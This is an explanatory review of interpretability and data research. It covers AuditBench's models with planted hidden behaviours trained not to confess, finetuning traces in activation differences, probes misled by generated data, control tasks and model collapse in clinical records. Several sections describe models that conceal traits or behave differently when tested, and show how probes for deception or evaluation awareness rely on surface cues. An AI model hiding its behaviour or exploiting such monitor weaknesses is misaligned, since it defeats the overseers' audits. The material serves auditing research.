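For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They planted the behaviour with generated documents in half the models and with sample conversations in the other half, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses each time.

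The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many openings for the target model to continue as raw text. Most of the gain came from the document-trained models, where the success rate was 82.6% or 86.6%, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess.

Tools that read or change the model's internals helped less. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching conversation-trained models, the rate rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. With stricter secrecy training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with chat alone.

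Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. For one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with the text-continuation tool. Another tool, which steered the models' activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

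The 2025 teams found a real objective, and the sparse autoencoder helped them. Their success does not show that they could also find an objective that a model acquired in ordinary training, without thousands of documents about it.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong the marks of finetuning can be. They assumed that an investigator has the model before and after finetuning but not the training data, and proceeded as follows:

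1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the planted trait.
2. At the middle layer, record the activations for each of the first five tokens, and subtract those of the original model from those of the finetuned one.
3. Average the differences over all 10,000 texts, which gives one list of numbers, or vector, for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each vector into words. One method inserts it into a prompt where the model has to repeat whatever comes before an arrow, so that the model names the word closest to the vector's meaning.
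5. Add each vector to the finetuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as possible without making the text incoherent.
6. Give the words and the altered answers to an AI agent, which has to describe what the model was finetuned to do.

Averaging is important because it shows the change in activations that finetuning causes on every text. Finetuning also changes the activations in ways that differ from text to text. If these changes are unrelated, averaging over 10,000 texts makes them about 100 times smaller, while the shared change stays the same size.

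They tried this on 33 model organisms of four kinds, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from generated documents. Six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine or investments, which also made them misbehave more broadly. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

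Between 20% and 80% of the translated words were related to the finetuning topic. The topic was often just as clear from the altered answers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

A second AI model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a grade of 2 meant the agent had named the topic, and higher grades required specific facts. The table compares agents given the activation differences with the best agent that could only chat with the models.

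| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the differences was more than twice as good at naming the broad objective and about 30 times as good at the details. The second ratio is rough because the 1% figure behind it represents very few successes. The chat-only agents did very well on the guessing-game models, which revealed what game they were playing.

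The agent recognised the cat model's preference without sending any prompts, although that model's training data contained only numbers. There was only one such model, so this doesn't show that the method finds every preference planted this way.

The traces were also readable when Minder and colleagues compared the finetuned model with the version from before its developers trained it to chat. That difference also includes the effects of the chat training, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. Ordinary chat training by itself left little or no readable trace.

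### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspected that the cause was the sameness of the finetuning data. If 40,000 documents are all about baking, a model can predict them better by always giving baking-related words a higher probability, even before the text has mentioned baking. Training does not correct this, because the data contain no documents on other subjects.

To test the explanation, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the original model's value at each token, then measured how well the finetuned model predicted text. Suppose an activation is (5, 2) in the finetuned model and (1, 1) in the original, and the average difference lies entirely in the first number. The corrected activation is then (1, 2).

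This made all three models worse at predicting the finetuning documents, so the constant expectation had been useful there. On ordinary web text, it made two of the models better and the third slightly worse, but altering the third model's activations in unrelated directions hurt it about as much. Minder and colleagues therefore describe the trace as a form of overfitting.

If this explanation is right, more varied data should weaken the trace. To test this, the researchers kept the 40,000 documents and mixed in up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Even 4,000 pieces reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 for any model, though one model still produced some relevant words at every ratio. The extra text also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in the smallest Llama model, so the trace may have weakened partly because the beliefs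 did.

These results may also partly explain why the document-trained models in the 56-model benchmark were easier to audit than the conversation-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the data for the conversation-trained models, but describe no such mixture for the 40,000 documents used to plant each behaviour in the document-trained models.

Mixing in unrelated data does not always make a planted quirk harder to find, however. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted their seven training recipes so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested how easily several tools could detect the quirks, including an activation oracle, which is a language model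 trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

The two studies do not directly conflict, because Minder and colleagues mixed data only for the false-fact models, while Szablewski and colleagues also used models trained on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on text about a single subject is probably one of several causes of the traces. In the submarine family, models trained on generated conversations were usually harder to read than those trained on existing ones, so generated text does not always leave the stronger trace.

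### What this means for naturally acquired traits

A tool that finds a planted trait gets credit for detecting hidden traits. But a model that becomes deceptive or flattering during ordinary training learns this from a small part of a large, varied data set. If the tool relied on the finetuning data being uniform, the 91% success rate is little evidence of how well it would work on such a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

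Szablewski and colleagues came closer to the natural case by repeating one full stage of a model's training with the quirk mixed into the original data. The activation oracle identified the quirk in these models in 10.8% of attempts on average. The researchers also trained students on answers from quirky teachers, using a different base model for each student to avoid subliminal learning. The oracle found the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on the students and 41.1% on the directly trained models. The rate may be lower for students because they learn the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style and are never trained on the odd text used to plant it.

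An unrealistic recipe can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the quirk models with the logit lens, a simple method that decodes a network's intermediate activations as words. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The tool may therefore miss a trait in a model damaged by finetuning that it would find in a healthy one. This is only a correlation, and the models also differed in other ways.

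Wang and colleagues advise against routinely adding chat data, because it changed how their models worded their reasoning. Instead, they average the finetuned weights with the original ones. In a medical model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, a mixture of 80% finetuned and 20% original weights kept the bias while bringing the model closer to its original behaviour.

A tool can also appear to find a trait that nobody planted. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a method that describes activation differences in sentences to models finetuned on particular words. For one base model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had not been trained on it. When the method names "book" for the model that was trained on it, that is therefore weak evidence that the method works. Researchers studying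 a natural trait have no list of right answers to help them catch such an error.

With model organisms, researchers know the right answer. They can also compare tools on the same model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and find out that a tool does not help. A tool that misses a trait planted with 40,000 documents on one subject is unlikely to find a fainter one. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about model organisms if researchers make them harder and more realistic. Their own method could also help someone who receives a narrowly finetuned model together with the original to find out what the new data were about.

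## Probes that find what paraphrasing put there

Slocum and colleagues generated documents to teach a model false facts. Developers more often generate text to help a model learn true facts, for example by having a second model rewrite the documents that contain them. The rewriting can change where a network stores a fact, and a probe may then detect an arrangement that the rewriting produced. Generated text can also distort a probe's results directly, when a researcher trains the probe on examples written by a language model.

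### A hundred thousand invented biographies

When a language model correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthday, it may be drawing on biographies in its training data, or the same question may have appeared there. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated these explanations by inventing 100,000 people. A program gave each person a unique name and a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The employer determined the sixth fact, the city of work. The program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing a template for each sentence from about 50.

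Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies alone. They then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed after 1,350 passes through the data. With five biographies per person, each with new wording and a new sentence order, the smaller model answered 96.6% correctly.

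To find out what had changed inside the network, Allen-Zhu and Li froze it, ran the biographies through it and trained linear probes on its last layer, letting the training adjust only the input layer slightly. The table compares the accuracy of the model's answers with that of a probe predicting the first token of a person's employer. The probe read the activations after the person's name but before any of the six facts. Always guessing the most common token would be right 1.5% of the time.

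| Biographies per person | Correct answers to test questions | Probe accuracy for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed sentence order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One, random order | 4.4% | 21.4% |
| Five, new wording, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, same sentences, random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five, new wording, random orders | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The columns do not match exactly, because the answers cover all six facts and had to be complete. In a stricter test, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the network only a person's full name. A probe's accuracy in predicting the facts from the name closely tracked the finetuned model's accuracy in answering questions.

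### Why rewriting attaches a fact to the name

In a biography with a fixed order, the employer comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. The model is trained only to predict the next token, so it can use any of these as the cue. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, more than 99% of the people have a unique combination of the two. The model can therefore learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works for Meta, without connecting Meta to a name. It will recite the biography perfectly, but a question that contains only the name lacks that cue.

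If the sentences are shuffled between versions, the employer may come first in one biography and last in another. Only the name always comes before it, so linking the name to the employer is the only rule that works in every version. Rewording alone helps less, because the same facts still come before the employer. With a single biography per person, the model answered 33% of the questions about the birth date, which always came straight after the name in the fixed order, and far fewer of those about the other facts.

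Two variations support this explanation. When every sentence used the person's full name instead of a pronoun, the probe's accuracy for the employer rose from about 2% to about 53%, even with one biography per person and a fixed sentence order. In another data set, the birth city always followed the birth date while the other sentences moved around, and the probe predicted the city much better once the text had given the date.

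A model can learn to answer questions about people who have only one biography each if its training data includes several biographies each for other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and left the original people with a single biography whose sentences were in random order. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When the biographies were written by a language model rather than a program, the same change raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not have this effect, so the model seems to need examples of the same kind of text.

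Mixing questions into the training data is another remedy besides rewriting. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, although each person had only one biography. They compare this to studying for an exam from past papers, because the model first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies.

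### From invented people to real models

These experiments used small models and artificial text. Allen-Zhu and Li note that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed the results with Llama-7B, which had already been trained on web text. They also note that their own follow-up found similar results with 20 million invented people.

Real models may need a fact stated in many more ways. A Stanford group that includes Hashimoto puts the number at hundreds to thousands. Five versions were enough for the invented people, but training used the equivalent of about 540 biographies per person, so each version came up more than 100 times. For facts that appear in only a few documents, the Stanford group generates a large body of new text from those documents and continues training on it.

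Models trained on varied text may also have some knowledge that remains tied to its wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* whether unstable internal knowledge explains why trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. They conclude that the model's representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

Researchers had earlier trained probes on models of web text and found that they could read facts about a person or place from the activations at its name. Allen-Zhu and Li's work with the biographies found that this arrangement depends on the variety of the training text, so the earlier finding may not reflect a general tendency of language models to organise knowledge this way. If a company rewrites its product manuals twenty times before training a model on them, a probe may find each product's details at the product's name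 partly because of the rewriting.

### When a language model writes the probe's examples

Language models often write the data used to train probes. Suppose a researcher wants a probe to detect dangerous conversations and has a model write 100 dangerous and 100 harmless ones. The word "urgent" appears in 90 of the dangerous conversations and 5 of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only this word would label 185 of the 200 correctly, and it would do about as well on held-out conversations from the same model.

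The researcher then applies the probe to 1,000 real conversations, 20 of them dangerous. "Urgent" appears in 4 of the 20 dangerous conversations and in 98 of the 980 harmless ones, perhaps because people are waiting for parcels. The probe flags 102 conversations, and 98 of them are false alarms. Its AUC is 0.925 on the generated conversations and 0.55 on the real ones.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, met this problem when they asked GPT-4o for examples of messages with high and low stakes. The examples relied too much on particular words, so they changed the procedure:

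1. GPT-4o invented pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, on the same subject and with the same kinds of people.
2. For each pair, it wrote two messages that were as similar as the situations allowed, in the same tone, style and language and of about the same length.
3. It rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and the researchers discarded the doubtful ones.
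4. They trained a classifier that saw only which words a message contained, and removed messages with the most telling words.

The word classifier was right 88.9% of the time on the generated data. Its most predictive words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 of these messages, using the activations of a model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the probes on six other data sets, five of them natural, including medical reports and conversations between doctors and patients. The average AUC was above 0.91. A classifier based on word statistics and trained on the same generated messages did far worse, so the probes had learned more than a list of words.

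The probe still depended partly on individual words. It gave a high-stakes label to a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes led it to label high-stakes messages as low-stakes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels.

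Adding as few as 32 real examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly. A probe trained on both generated and real examples did better than one trained on real examples alone, even with 256 real examples.

Checkervarty tested which generated data transfer best, using three concepts and 14 test sets. With 590 examples from a generator given only the definition of "high stakes", the AUC was 0.84–0.90, depending on the generator. When the prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the AUC rose to 0.93–0.95. For probes that detect whether a reply followed the user's instruction, the range moved from 0.67–0.79 to 0.71–0.93.

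More generated examples of the same kind did not close the remaining gap. Probes trained on real examples of the test set's kind reached an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00, while those trained on generated examples of that kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Filtering the generated data by words or shape made no difference, so giveaway words do not fully explain the gap. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real examples helped more, raising the AUC by up to 0.23.

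### A probe for being tested

Some researchers use probes to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They typically train the probes on benchmark questions as one class and users' chat messages as the other. But benchmark questions also differ from chat messages in format, often having four answer options and a rigid layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format using four groups of prompts. The first two were benchmark questions and chat messages, matched in length because the questions were originally about twice as long. The third was chat messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark-style questions, and the fourth was the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark. The table shows how often two probes classified each group as a test.

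| Prompts | Probe trained on the first two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a conversational benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe had learned the layout. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on it.

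It is less certain that the other probe learned the real distinction. Devbunova concludes that it did because format no longer matched the label in its training data, but each group came from a single kind of source, and the same language model had rewritten all the chat messages in benchmark format. The probe could therefore have learned to treat that model's style as a sign of ordinary use. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although researchers wrote those prompts to test models.

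While rewriting the questions, the language model had accidentally filled in answers to some of them. The usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of these questions as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94% or 95%.

Other researchers have removed the telling words instead. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 without the most predictive words. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the remaining cues usually led the probes to score benign text as more malicious. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that deleting the text that revealed a model's deliberate underperformance, flattery or bias lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points.

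Some probes don't depend on such cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that identify the kind of capability a user's request requires. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes identified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that saw only the text.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports that probes can identify which of six levels of thinking a question requires. Questions at different levels were about equally long, but a classifier based on word frequencies still identified the level 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The probe did better, but it adds only its improvement over that classifier.

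### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check described in the first section. Its probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the random version, which they call a control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. Because these tags don't follow grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

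A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could have come largely from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6, with 97.2% accuracy on the real tags.

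Control tasks can also change which part of a network appears to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the probe alone had learned the random tags, it should have been able to do so with any network's activations, so a high control score may partly reflect the network.

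Random labels also fail to control for a generator's habits. If the researcher assigned "dangerous" and "harmless" to the 200 generated conversations at random, a simple probe would score about 50% on new ones. The original probe's selectivity would then be about 42 points, which would look excellent even though that probe detects only "urgent".

A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one for probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes had to predict which activations would lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position and trained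 control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another.

The same method would show that the probe's accuracy comes from the word "urgent". The researcher would shuffle the labels among the 95 conversations that contain the word, and separately among the 105 that do not. The first group would still have 90 conversations labeled dangerous and the second 10, so detecting the word would again give 92.5% accuracy, and the selectivity would be zero. This works only if the researcher has already thought of the word. A control for "urgent" would not reveal that the dangerous conversations also have longer sentences.

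### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

In the biography experiments, the probe's results match the model's behaviour. When a probe could read a person's facts from their name, the model could also answer questions about people whose questions were not in its training data. The structure is therefore real, and a researcher's only mistake would be to credit it to the network's design when it came from shuffled sentences. Finding this structure also does not show that the facts are true. Rewriting attached invented employers to invented names, and it could attach a planted falsehood in the same way.

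The "urgent" probe has no such support. Because the labels in its training data tracked the presence of a word, it could get the same score whether the network represents danger well, badly or not at all. Testing the probe on real conversations would show that it is unreliable, but not how well the network represents danger.

Agreement between a probe and behaviour is still a correlation, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. Devbunova cites a study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it was being tested, found a direction in its activations linked to this behaviour, and suppressed the behaviour by removing that direction. This is evidence that the model used the direction, though they had trained it to have the behaviour.

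## Models trained on their own output, and what happens to clinical records

In most of the cases so far, a model or program produced data once and another model learned from it. If the second model then writes training data for a third, and the third for a fourth, each generation adds its own errors to those it learned. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. It could affect any developer who trains on web text, some of which now comes from language models. It could also affect hospitals, where language models draft notes that may later be used to train medical models. Text written by models can carry benchmark questions into the training data, and it can also replace the variety of real data with patterns that come from the copying.

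### A normal distribution copied a hundred times

A chain of copies can lose variety even if each model learns as well as its data allow. Start with 100 measurements from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and repeat two steps:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the 100 points by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the points most probable. The mean is the points' average, and the variance is their average squared distance from it.
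2. Draw 100 new points from the fitted distribution and discard the old ones.

The points lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is 1% too small on average. The expected variance is therefore 0.99 after the first fit, 0.98 after the second and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after the hundredth. The median is lower, at about 0.13, because a few chains whose variance happened to grow raise the average.

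Dividing the sum of squared distances by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1 however long the chain runs, but the variance in a typical chain still shrinks. Suppose a sum of money rises or falls by half at each step, with equal chances. Its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. The fitted variance behaves the same way in much smaller steps, and its median after 100 generations is about 0.36. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove for a similar chain that the probability of the variance being below any given threshold approaches 1 as the chain gets longer, while the average squared error grows without limit because a few chains grow very large.

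The mean drifts as well. Each generation's average differs from the previous mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and these errors accumulate as a random walk. If the spread stayed at 1, the mean would typically end up one standard deviation from its starting point after 100 generations.

Larger samples slow both effects. With a million points in each generation, the expected loss of variance over 100 generations is about 0.01%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time until the spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of points per generation. Xu and colleagues show that stopping the drift altogether requires samples that grow faster than in proportion to the generation number. If samples start at 100 points and double each generation, the typical error of the mean never exceeds about 0.14 standard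 deviations.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Text is made up of separate items, such as words or diagnoses, and an item can vanish completely. Suppose a word occurs λ times in the original data, and each model learns the exact word frequencies of its training text and writes the same amount of new text. The probability that the word is missing from the first model's text by chance is about e^(−λ). For longer chains, Suresh and colleagues derive a probability close to e^(−λgₖ) that the word has disappeared by generation k, where g₁ = 1 and gₖ = 1 − e^(−gₖ₋₁) for later generations. The table shows the results.

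| Occurrences in the original data | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 4 generations | Gone after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 15% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | practically never |

Once a word is missing from the training data, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can't return. The surviving words become more frequent. If the copying continues long enough, only one item remains, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. The same applies to a finding that a report either mentions or leaves out. If 20% of the original reports mention it, there is an 80% chance that it will end up in none of them and a 20% chance that it will end up in all of them. Anyone who studied only the last generation would find a perfect regularity that the copying had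 produced by chance.

### The experiments of 2024

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data and is often much less varied. They name three sources of error: a finite sample misses some of the original data, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may not find the best version of the model. The normal-distribution example has only the first source of error.

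In their main experiment, they finetuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the text and had it generate the next 64. They trained the next generation on the resulting artificial data set, which was as large as the original.

Shumailov and colleagues measured performance by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Finetuning on the real text lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. Over the following generations, which were trained only on generated text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers added a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

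The generated text got worse too. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repeated phrases were causing the collapse, so they penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

Using beam search to generate the text probably sped up the loss of variety. Beam search follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so the model leaves out rare sentences even if it has learned them.

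### Whether developers would train this way

In these experiments, each generation's data mostly or completely replace the earlier data. Critics point out that the old web does not disappear when a developer releases a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with accumulating them, so that each generation trained on the original data plus everything the earlier generations wrote. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch in each generation, using short children's stories. The error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they accumulated them.

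Accumulation also gave each model more training data. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data but generated enough new data to match the accumulated total. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

The normal-distribution example shows why accumulation helps. If the pool gains 100 new points in each generation, they scatter around the current estimate of the mean, so only their random error moves the pool's average. In generation i, the new points make up 1/i of the pool, so they add only 1/i² as much variance to the estimate as the first 100 points did. After 100 generations, only 1% of the pool is real, but the variance of the estimate is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000, or 1.63 times that of the first model, and it can never exceed 1.65 times. If each new set of 100 points replaced the old data, the variance would be 100 times as large. If each generation trained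 only on new points from the latest model, in sets that grew at the same rate as the pool, it would be 5.2 times as large.

Generated data can do harm even when the error has an upper limit. In this example, the model trained on the pool still has 63% more variance than one trained on the original 100 points alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same objection to accumulation. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

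Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), proving for linear regression that synthetic data making up as little as 1% of the training set can stop larger training sets from improving the model. To illustrate with a simple average, suppose a generator's average is off by 0.1 standard deviations and its output makes up 10% of the data. The combined average is then off by 0.01, however many rows there are. Ordinary random error falls to 0.01 at 10,000 rows, so adding more rows beyond that helps little. With 1% synthetic data, the combined average is off by 0.001, and random error falls to that level only at about a million rows. In general, the extra squared error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so a small share matters little until the model is otherwise very accurate.

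Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data differ considerably from the real data. Their theory predicts that this reverses once a model has more parameters than training examples.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that a generator's only fault is random fitting error, which a growing pool of data dilutes. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the generator differs from reality by a fixed amount that does not shrink as the data grow. Both could be right about different parts of the same model. A wrong frequency for an unusual surname is probably a random error, while a habit of writing cheerful endings may persist however much text the generator was trained on. In their language experiments, both groups used stories written by earlier language models as the original data, so the results measure distance from those models' text, not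 from human writing.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood to accumulating data avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that the sample size grows at least slowly with the number of generations. It also constructs artificial cases that violate these assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

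Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, a loss of variance and a loss of rare cases. One image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse. The language experiments by Shumailov and colleagues are also ambiguous. In the 2023 version, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

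Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic loss of quality unlikely because developers keep their old data, add new data and filter both. The web holds about a quadrillion tokens, so under a simple model of copying, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse was approaching. But this estimate includes only the error from finite samples. They expect models to lose some rare cases, and say nobody knows how many or how quickly. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

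By 2026, the two sides agreed that models collapse when each generation's data replace the last. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable for normal distributions, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continuing to use real human data as the standard remedy, and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many. The effect of mixing real and synthetic data is less settled. *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that carefully accumulating data can prevent catastrophe, but that synthetic data still make it harder to improve models by adding data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still treat collapse as a threat to the trustworthiness of generative models.

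### Clinical records over four generations

Losing rare cases is especially harmful in medicine, where a doctor may read hundreds of normal chest X-rays to find one tumour. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how quickly medical models lose rare cases. The table lists the study's starting data.

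| Material | Real examples | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 216,307 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| Clinical notes from several specialties | 790 | GPT-2 |
| Instructions for patients leaving hospital | 9,464 | GPT-2, 355 million parameters |
| Glaucoma records | 1,000 | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
| Chest X-rays with their reports | 9,781 | R2GenGPT, which writes reports from images |
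| Chest X-rays alone | 5,534 | An image generator |

The researchers finetuned generation 0 on the real examples and had it write a synthetic set. For generation 1, they finetuned a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on only that synthetic set, and continued this way to generation 4. Because every generation started from the same model, the damage must have come from the data and not from repeated finetuning of one network.

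The next table shows the results for the 790 clinical notes. The counts describe the text, and the perplexity measures how badly the corresponding model predicts real notes.

| Text | Different words | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| Synthetic, generation 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| Synthetic, generation 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
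| Synthetic, generation 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| Synthetic, generation 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

Part of the first drop in medical terms is due to length, because a shorter text uses fewer different terms. He and colleagues report the ratio of different words to all words, which implies that the real notes contained about 447,000 words and the first synthetic set about 260,000. The synthetic sets were all of similar length, so the later fall from 464 to 222 terms is a real loss.

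The X-ray reports lost even more. Their vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200, and 95% of the reports in generation 4 followed a narrow template. In a sample of these reports, the words "mass", "nodule" and "fracture" did not appear.

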